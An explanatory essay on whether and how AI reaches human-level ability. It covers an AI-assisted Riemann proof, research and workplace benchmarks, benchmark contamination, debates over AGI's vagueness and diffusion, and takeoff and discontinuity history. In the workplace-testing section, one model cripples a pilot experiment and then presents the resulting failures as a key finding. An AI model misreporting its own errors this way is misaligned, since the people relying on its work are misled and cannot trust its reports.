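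Claude had human help with the proof. By his own account, Alpöge started in a simpler setting and then led the work to one where he saw a chance of combining two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The work took months of repeated, expert-guided sessions. *Quanta Magazine*, cited in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), contrasted this with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those less famous results are probably better evidence of what a machine can do without help.

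There have been other major results. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof, according to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. OpenAI also has a computer-checked proof of part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics of particle physics. Physicists appointed by OpenAI have affirmed it, but the 1,147-page written version is still unreleased, according to Linford (2026), *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*.

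The Riemann proof is also a good test of LeCun's formula. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong and nothing corrected the errors, the chance of 17 million correct lines in a row would be about one in 24 million. Lean keeps errors from accumulating, because it rejects an invalid step at once and the model can try again. Long chains of work are therefore possible wherever a reliable checker exists. Most jobs have nothing like Lean. Nobody can run a program to find out whether a business plan is sound or whether a letter to a grieving customer has the right tone.

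### Choosing what to research

A choice of experiment is harder to check than a proof, and many people expected choosing experiments to remain a human skill for longer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent always ran them, so programming skill made little difference. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt on each task by any of the 24 experts they recruited. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. Model efficiency on the test had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

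A similarly named test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), gave a less favourable result. It had models compare 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and say which was better. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Other researchers would agree with them an estimated 77 percent of the time, and chance would give 50 percent. The two findings are compatible, because *TASTE* measures agreement with expert opinion and *TasteVal* measures how well the experiments turned out. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks on *TASTE* when it disagreed with them. However, *TasteVal*'s tasks give results quickly, while it may take years to learn whether a safety proposal was good. Nobody yet knows whether models that choose good short experiments can also choose good long ones.

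### Office work and physical work

Epoch AI has tested whether AI could replace its staff. In the first full round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders applied the standards they would use for an employee, and a score of 100 percent meant Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

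While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or noticing what a set of examples had in common. Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or sent back each piece of work if a person had submitted it.

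Newer models did not meet the standard either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six in November, and none reached the level Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they rated their own output above better human work. This last problem is worrying because a system that can't tell good work from bad will not improve much by checking its own. However, if the two rounds of testing are comparable, Fable 5.2 closed about half of the gap between Fable 5.1's score and 100 percent. Epoch had also dropped the task of making basic charts, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

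Eleven tasks at one research group are a small sample, but tests elsewhere also show large gaps. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scores 12 percent on their test of specialist work in fields such as chip design, law and finance. They designed the test to be hard for the best models, so the score doesn't mean that AI can do only 12 percent of such work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management professor Ethan Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, measured against most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He adds that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. His standard leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs.

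LeCun's criticism is strongest when applied to physical work. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but engineers built those systems specifically for driving, so they provide little evidence of what a scaled-up language model could do. A closer test came in April 2025, when the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot whose control software was developed from a model trained on text and images. The robot tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to it, though it still made mistakes. This is some evidence that present methods extend to physical tasks, but the robot's performance is far from that of a professional cleaner, let alone a plumber.

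### Why scores can mislead

A model may do well on a test because it has already seen the answers, which researchers call contamination. Training data includes much of the public internet, and test questions often end up there. A test can also be faulty, or developers can train a model on so many similar questions that its score rises faster than its general ability. Hong and colleagues compare such training to coaching a pupil for an American college entrance exam.

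In February 2026, OpenAI found serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a leading test of programming. The test has 500 problems, each taken from a public software project. The model has to fix a reported bug, and hidden checks determine whether it has succeeded. OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved and found that 82 of them (59.4 percent) were flawed. In 49 of these, the checks rejected correct solutions for not following a particular detail of the original fix, and in 26 they required features that the problem never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

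Bad checks lower scores, while memorized answers raise them. If none of the 82 flawed problems had a fair solution, an honest programmer could score at most 83.6 percent, and a higher score would suggest memorization rather than skill. The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which it chose because they had given its model trouble. SWE-bench Verified is not the only flawed benchmark. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in the autumn of 2026, it could verify only one. Three were flawed, and the other four came with too little information to judge.

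One remedy is to test models on material they cannot have seen. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten programming tasks from private code that the company licensed from other businesses. The best system, Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's own harness, solved 38.8 percent. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had reached about 80 percent months earlier. Contamination probably explains part of the difference, but the private tasks may also be harder, since they involve things like tax calculations spread across several programs.

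The FrontierMath score is also open to some doubt. The benchmark's problems are mostly unpublished, but OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and had access to many of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch held back.

No such doubt applies to the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no answer to leak. The checking could still have gone wrong, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out within a day. They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code runs without errors, that it proves that statement and not an easier one, and that several independently written checkers accept it. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) recalls that people using AI had found a number of bugs in Lean's checkers earlier that year, which made using several checkers more important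 than usual. The volunteers included one that Breitner had just written, which comes with a formal proof of its reliability.

A Lean check covers only the Lean version of a proof. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. The Riemann proof has no written version. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Explaining a proof to colleagues is part of a mathematician's job, and the machine did this at far below human level even though its proof was beyond anything people had managed.

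Checked proofs also can't show how often a model fails, or how well it would do work that nobody can check. Contamination can't explain poor results, since it only makes models look better. A critic of Epoch's workplace test would have to argue instead that the graders were too strict or that the harness held the models back. Both are possible, but neither would easily explain why a model mistook its own faulty settings for a discovery.

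### What would show a ceiling, or the lack of one

If several generations of models, each trained with much more computing power than the last, made almost no progress on fresh, private tests of ordinary work, that would suggest present methods had reached their limit. A single disappointing year would not show this, because a shortage of chips or money could have the same effect. The evidence would be stronger if the same failures persisted, for example if models kept getting better at mathematics but still played their tenth game of Earthborne Rangers no better than their first. LeCun would have an even better case if a system built around a world model overtook language models with less data and computation.

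Evidence that present methods have no ceiling would require more than another record in mathematics. Models built by these methods would have to reach 100 percent on Epoch's tasks, and then do equally well on tests that other employers set from their own unseen work. They would also have to become noticeably more useful after a few months in the same office. For physical work, a robot would have to do the chores in an unfamiliar house for a week, without human help, about as well as a hired cleaner.

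Some outcomes would not settle the disagreement. If a developer adds a way for a model to keep updating its weights as it works, LeCun's supporters could say that the old methods failed, and his opponents could say that the new system is still a large neural network with more training. That dispute would matter more to historians and investors than to people asking whether the machine can do the job. LeCun's forecast is easier to test. He said in April 2026 that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced they were on a good path to human intelligence without having reached it. If machines match people across most kinds of work before April 2031, that forecast will be wrong, whatever methods were used.

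## The case for a gradual arrival without a milestone

The deadline for LeCun's forecast is April 2031, but people may still disagree then about whether machines match human performance. Many researchers expect such disagreements to last for years, because they think human-level performance will arrive in many steps, none of which clearly marks its arrival. They have four reasons, often presented as one: a machine's abilities improve at different rates, "human-level" is a vague term, capability grows in small steps, and a technology changes the economy only through diffusion, its spread through firms and institutions.

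Each of these could be true without the others. If every ability reached human level at the same time, there would be a clear milestone, but hospitals and courts would still need years to change how they work. And even if everyone agreed on an exact definition of "human-level", a machine might reach that level gradually or pass it suddenly.

### Uneven abilities

Because machines have a jagged profile, their abilities reach human level at different times, and the dates can be far apart. Suppose a machine has five abilities, each scored so that 1 means it does as well as a typical professional and 4 means it does four times as well. The first four scores double every year, and the last doubles every two years.

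| Ability | Now | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 100 | 200 | 800 | 25,600 |
| Translating | 4 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Programming | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 128 |
| Planning a project | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 | 32 |
| Learning on the job | 0.0625 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1 |

The date on which this machine reaches human level depends on how someone combines the scores:

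- The ordinary average is already about 21, and it passed 1 more than four years ago. Nearly all of it comes from recalling facts.
- The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together, is 1.5625^(1/5), or about 1.09. It passed 1 about seven weeks ago.
- The median ability, programming, reaches 1 after one year.
- Four of the five abilities have reached 1 after three years.
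- All five have reached 1 after eight years.

Nothing in the table jumps. Two people could agree about every number in it, yet one could say that the machine has reached human level today and the other that it will take eight more years. By the time the last ability reaches 1, the machine recalls facts 25,600 times as well as a professional, so "human-level" is a strange description of it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what may follow AGI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

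Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, thinks AI's uneven abilities have made the term AGI nearly useless. She points out that if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the common definitions at about the same time. Instead, serious people claimed in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had been achieved, while others still thought it was at least a decade away.

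The example is simplified. Nobody knows how to measure whether one project plan is twice as good as another, and real rates of improvement change. The gaps between the dates would also shrink if the slow abilities started improving faster. If researchers found a method that made learning on the job double every three months, that ability would reach 1 after one year, and all five would reach it after three years instead of eight. Uneven abilities are therefore a good reason to expect several arrival dates, but a weak reason to expect them to be far apart.

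The human standard can rise too. Genewein and colleagues note that people become more capable as their tools and education improve. If professionals got 10 percent better each year at learning on the job, the machine in the example would need about eleven years instead of eight to catch up with them. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing machines with today's median person.

### A vague standard

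A term is vague if it has clear cases on both sides and borderline cases in between. A machine that can do 100 of the 10,000 tasks in an office is clearly not at human level there. Learning one more task doesn't seem enough to bring it to human level. But if one more task is never enough, then after learning the other 9,900 the machine can do everything in the office and is still not at human level. The ancient Greeks had the same puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap.

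Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with this reasoning. Timothy Williamson holds that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, but that nobody can know what it is. Others say a statement containing a vague word is definitely true only if it is true on every reasonable way of making the word precise. On that view, the machine in the example is definitely at human level after eight years. If the geometric mean is a reasonable standard, the machine is a borderline case until then. On either view there is no milestone, because no observable event would persuade informed people that the machine had just crossed the line.

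In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the arrival of AGI to driving into the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco, which has no obvious edge. A driver may not be able to say when they arrived, even while crossing the Bay Bridge. Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, had written in January that he was sure AGI had arrived and equally sure that nobody would ever know exactly when. According to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" in September while welcoming the "AGI era".

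A scale of levels, such as DeepMind's, replaces a single threshold with several. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reports that even the 2025 update of DeepMind's paper rated AI as "emerging" and not yet "competent". The levels allow a more detailed answer than yes or no, but each is vague in the same way, since "most cognitive tasks" has no exact meaning.

Majumdar (2026) makes a more radical criticism in *The Relativity of AGI*, calling human-level intelligence a "sociological comparison" that cannot serve as a theoretical definition. Majumdar argues that people differ too much in ability, education and access to tools for "human" to be a fixed standard. Even a fixed human standard would not amount to generality, because people are good at the tasks their surroundings prepared them for and bad at others, such as arithmetic with large numbers.

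Majumdar's alternative is to treat AGI as a relation and write it as

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Here A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ describes how often each task comes up, Π measures performance, and B is a budget of time, computing power and other resources. Majumdar considers the claim that A is AGI undefined, rather than false, until someone specifies the other four. Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can turn a system that meets the standard into one that doesn't.

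Suppose an office requires a success rate of 90 percent, and a machine handles 95 percent of invoices correctly but only 40 percent of complaints. If complaints are 9 percent of the work and invoices are the rest, the machine's overall rate is 90.05 percent and it passes. If complaints rise to 10 percent, its rate falls to 89.5 percent and it fails. The office would hardly notice a drop of about half a percentage point. In a case like this, a small change in the mix of work changes whether the machine passes but barely affects how useful it is.

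Majumdar is right that any serious claim about AGI should specify the tasks and the people. But employers make sociological comparisons whenever they choose between applicants, and these comparisons are useful even though no theorem depends on them.

### Growth in small steps

A vague line doesn't guarantee a slow approach to it, so the claim that AI improves in small steps needs evidence of its own. Genewein and colleagues offer some by estimating the growth of *effective compute*, the amount of computing power available after allowing for more efficient software. They multiply three yearly growth rates:

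1.5 (computing power per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (efficiency of software) = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold growth a year. They say the gains in software efficiency came mostly from many small changes, and less from breakthroughs like the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

A quantity that grows tenfold a year at a steady rate grows about 0.6 percent a day. No single day's growth would be remarkable, but after ten years the total would be ten billion times as large. Genewein and colleagues think that if progress keeps accelerating, the future may look more like a series of transformations than a single step caused by the arrival of AGI.

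Effective compute is not the same as capability, though. Genewein and colleagues say that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between. Developers also release models in distinct versions, so users may see a sudden improvement after months of steady progress by researchers. A few past technologies improved in sudden leaps, and the record of small changes in AI software doesn't rule out a large one.

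Genewein and colleagues have a theoretical reason, too, for not looking for an exact threshold. They use a measure of intelligence devised by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both of whom contributed to the report. It is a weighted total of a system's scores on every task that a computer could set:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ)

V(μ) is the system's expected score on task μ. K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that specifies the task, so a task that takes ten more digits to specify counts for 1/1,024 as much. Nobody can calculate this total exactly, but it gives a continuous scale, and nothing in the formula makes the median person's position on that scale special. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) also begins with "the continuum of general intelligence".

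The Legg–Hutter measure supports the claim that human level is not a natural boundary, but it leaves open how quickly machines will pass that level, because movement along a continuous scale can still be sudden.

Altman writes in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". This is true of exponential growth in general. Something that doubles every year will be 32 times as large in five years, and was one thirty-second as large five years ago. A graph drawn to today's scale therefore shows a nearly flat past and a nearly vertical future, but a graph drawn in any earlier year, to that year's scale, would have looked the same. The apparent steepness of future progress is therefore no evidence that a special moment is near.

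Altman also thinks that people stop noticing progress because they get used to it. Someone amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonders when it will write a beautiful novel. That seems true, but it is more a fact about people than about the pace of AI. Many office workers got used to working from home within weeks in 2020, even though that change was abrupt. Altman does not expect slow progress either. He thinks AI might help researchers do a decade's work in a year, or even a month. His company also benefits if the public sees the change as gentle.

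### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In May 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AGI is not a milestone" in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argue that businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans if a company declared it had built AGI. They were responding to the release of OpenAI's o3, which could search the web and use other tools as it reasoned. The economist Tyler Cowen thought o3 was AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement.

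Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear milestone because the explosion proved that the bomb worked, and its use immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect AGI to have no such milestone. They argue that no level of capability has special significance, so there will be no event to observe, and that the economic effects will take decades and may disappoint.

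Narayanan and Kapoor divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a serious fault in each. One kind defines AGI by its impact, as OpenAI does with its standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. They like the emphasis on work but object that such a definition describes the world and not the system. For example, whether a machine can do a medical researcher's job depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which society should not allow. Nobody can settle such questions in a laboratory, so nobody can use an impact definition to warn of what is coming.

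Other definitions concern a system's internals, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect. Internals are hard to observe, and machines keep passing behavioural tests, including Turing's, without the humanlike internals the tests were meant to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform society long before it resembles a person in every respect, so a system would meet such a definition too late for it to be useful.

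The most common definitions concern behaviour on tests. A machine could meet such a definition and still fail at ordinary work, because developers can train it for the test. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a future version of o3, which would count as superhuman at chess because it could download and run a chess program, but might fail badly at many real jobs.

The reaction to o3 suggests that people won't know AGI when they see it. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that people disagreed about o3 because they had different kinds of work in mind. A general ability may be nearly enough for a useful product in one field and far from enough in another. They noted that nobody had yet released a useful AI agent for booking travel, a task people find easy.

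The criticism of impact definitions is the most convincing, and it resembles Morris and colleagues' objection to OpenAI's standard. The criticism of tests is weaker, because it applies mainly to public tests that developers can practise for. A machine that passed workplace tests like Epoch AI's in many firms would be hard to dismiss.

Narayanan and Kapoor also ask why, if AGI is so momentous, its arrival wouldn't be obvious. An event that is hard to observe is a poor milestone, but it can still be momentous. The first human infection in a pandemic, for example, happens on a particular day, and usually nobody recognizes it until much later, if at all.

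### Diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow because electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through society after the main inventions. They developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their use of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world through "millions of boring little business process adaptations". In their account, developers first have to turn a capability into a product that suits a particular trade. Firms then have to train staff and reorganize work, and governments may have to change laws. Annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 percent, but it was extraordinary because it continued for decades. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year is about seven times as large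 after a century, though no single year looks revolutionary.

Machines could reach human level abruptly in the laboratory even if diffusion is slow, because diffusion concerns their effects rather than their abilities. Diffusion also might not be slow. A factory owner who switched from steam to electricity often had to rearrange the whole building, whereas an improved model can reach millions of users overnight. A human-level machine could also do some of the work of adoption, such as connecting old software to new or training employees.

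*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives an example that supports the slower view. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulations. Smarter AI would not shorten them much unless regulators accepted new kinds of evidence, such as computer simulations. This seems right for drugs, but the argument is much weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research without waiting for customers or regulators.

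Narayanan and Kapoor have restated their view several times. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) lists the milestone essay among the follow-ups to their original paper. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk in Seoul in July, Narayanan said that no milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also said that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, causes a discontinuity.

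That condition has become more prominent, though the milestone essay already admitted that self-improvement might bring some sudden effects. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL, a research organization whose first agenda item is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that people and organizations will set the pace of social change. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written.

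The condition weakens the claim considerably, because most people who expect an abrupt change expect self-improvement to cause it. The claim then is only that AI will have no sudden effects unless the most likely cause of sudden effects occurs. This is still useful to a government that plans to treat a company's announcement of AGI as an emergency, but it doesn't rule out an emergency.

### Why a vague boundary can still matter

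The main objection to this view is that a vague boundary can separate two very different things. Nobody can name the day a village became a city, but the city needs sewers that the village could manage without. Likewise, a world where machines can do almost any job would be very different from one where they can't, even if historians never agree on when the change happened. Someone can accept that there will be no milestone and still think human-level machines will be the most important invention of the century.

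People also set exact limits where the real boundary is vague, because they need to act. In England it is an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. A driver with 81 is hardly more dangerous than one with 79, but the police need a number. A government could choose a score on a private test and require extra safety checks for any system that exceeds it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government would learn very little from a company's announcement based on the company's own definition. But if the government had set a threshold in advance, people would already have agreed what to do when a system reached it.

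Toner recommends choosing thresholds by what they would cause. Someone who expects AI to set off an intelligence explosion should talk about fully automated AI research, and someone who fears permanent mass unemployment, about AI that is as adaptable as people. She also suggests AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. These thresholds are not perfectly sharp either, since it is unclear, for example, whether research would count as fully automated if a person still approved the budget. But there is a reason to care about each of them, which is no longer true of "AGI".

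Smooth progress can also have sudden effects. Suppose a job needs all five abilities from the invented example. An employer who tests the machine once a year will see it fail every time until the eighth year, when it can do the whole job. The change would be abrupt for anyone who held that job. Across the economy it would be more gradual, because jobs need different abilities. After one year the machine could do work that needs only translating and programming, and after three years it could do work that also needs planning.

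This pattern could change if the machine became able to do AI research, because it might then speed up its own improvement. If it did, the doubling times in the example would shorten, and the remaining arrival dates would move closer together.

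## The case for an abrupt jump, and the evidence on whether progress jumps

The idea that machines might speed up their own improvement goes back at least to 1965. In that year the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. He argued roughly as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
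2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than 22 percent better than the first.

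### Returns on reinvestment

Whether Good was right depends on how much extra intelligence an AI system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, since it can use that gain to make the next improvement. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how large this gain would be in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

A simple model shows why the answer matters. Suppose each doubling of a system's capability also doubles the research it can do, and each doubling takes *d* times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes *d*/2 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months:

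| *d* | Length of successive doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.75, 5.1 … | Progress keeps accelerating |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 … | Progress slows down |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Real progress would reach some limit before then, but there might be a great many doublings first. The row still contains no jump, because each doubling takes only a quarter less time than the previous one. An intelligence explosion could therefore be gradual, in the sense that no step stands out, and still be over within a few years.

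Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns might be high came from evolution. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a broadly similar design, but only humans have built telescopes and cities. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Engineers try to make every version of a machine useful, so they are less likely than evolution to miss an easy gain for long.

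A jump might also come from one missing insight, without any self-improvement. Suppose human-level performance depends on a principle that nobody has discovered. Existing systems would keep failing at some tasks however many chips they ran on. Whoever found the principle could apply it at once in data centres that companies had built for less effective methods. The longer the discovery took, the more computing power would be available, and the bigger the jump might be.

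### Worse versions first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a jump is unlikely because it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expects someone to build a slightly worse AGI before the real one. The worse version would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as with the real one. Applied to Good's argument, this means AI that is mediocre at research will speed up research before AI that is brilliant at it exists.

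Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines a "slow takeoff" as the economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. This would still be fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, while the world economy grows by about 3 percent a year and takes more than two decades to double.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but nobody would want to ski down. The essay discusses researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 percent in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

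Christiano's principle has exceptions, because slightly worse versions of some things are useless. For example, a bridge that spans nine-tenths of a river carries no traffic. History can partly show how often technologies are like this.

### Ten large jumps

The research group AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in 37 technological trends (38 in some of its counts). AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention reaches 800, it delivers 100 years of progress in five years, so it is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts called a discontinuity "large" if it was worth at least 100 years, and "robust" if the researchers judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend. Ten events met both conditions:

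| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
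| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconductivity | 140 |

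Grace (2020) says in *Discontinuous progress in history* that much of the data behind these figures seems somewhat unreliable and that the method involves many judgements. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. But warships, which the researchers used as a stand-in, had been growing faster and faster. If that acceleration was the real trend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

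Some of the ten also delivered little of what people wanted. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and worked for about a month. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts could not show that they were cheaper. In general, jumps were more common in single features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures of how well it did its job.

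Two cases support the argument from a missing insight. Nuclear weapons used a recently discovered physical process, and they needed a critical mass of material, so a much smaller bomb of the same design would not have exploded. The other case is superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. Physicists had thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but in 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and a year later a related one did so above 90 kelvin. The worse version came first, as Christiano would expect, but only a year earlier.

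### What the base rate means for AI

About a third of the trends contained a large, robust jump at some point, and the average rate was 0.1 percent per trend per year, or about a 1 percent chance per decade. AI Impacts chose trends that it thought might contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower. But most of the jumps it found came after 1800, and the average includes long periods when little happened.

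The two AI trends in the study were fairly smooth. Between 1984 and 2018, chess programs never made a sudden gain equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Image recognition didn't either when AlexNet appeared in 2012, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. Both skills are narrow, and two examples are too few to establish much about general ability.

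The base rate is evidence against expecting a jump merely because AI is important. Penicillin was important too, and AI Impacts found no jump in American syphilis deaths when it arrived. But the base rate is much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which would depend on AI systems helping to design their successors, as pyramids and bridges did not.

Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in pace. Grace found 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old rate.

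### How planes overtook ships

The 1919 flight shows how steady improvements can produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, but its longest flight that year was 852 feet.

Both speed and range then improved. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic in about 16 hours, at around 120 miles per hour. If growth had been constant since 1903, speed would have risen by about 9 percent a year, and range by about 78 percent a year to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed for a crossing. At those rates, a plane in 1918 could have flown 900 miles at 112 miles per hour. It would have been nearly four times as fast as any liner, but it would have had no effect on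 the transatlantic record because it lacked the range to cross.

In 1919, Atlantic crossing times jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the previous rate, though the trend in plane speeds showed no great surprise. AI could produce the same kind of jump in any job that needs several abilities at once, because years of improvement may show only when the last ability reaches human level. Grace points out that someone watching both trends could have predicted the similar jump from intercontinental missiles, so an abrupt effect need not be a surprise.

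### When the measure makes the jump

A test can also create a jump. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must go right, and a model's chance of completing each step rises by five percentage points a year:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model improves steadily, but its score on the whole task rises more than fivefold in three years. The effect is far stronger with 100 steps. A model that gets 95 percent of steps right finishes fewer than one task in a hundred, but at 99 percent, it finishes more than a third.

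This was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that larger language models have and smaller ones lack. Small versions of GPT-3, for example, got almost no three-digit additions right, while larger versions did much better. Some people took this as a sign that bigger models might suddenly acquire unexpected abilities.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. With enough test questions, even the small models scored better than chance. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing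 or close to it.

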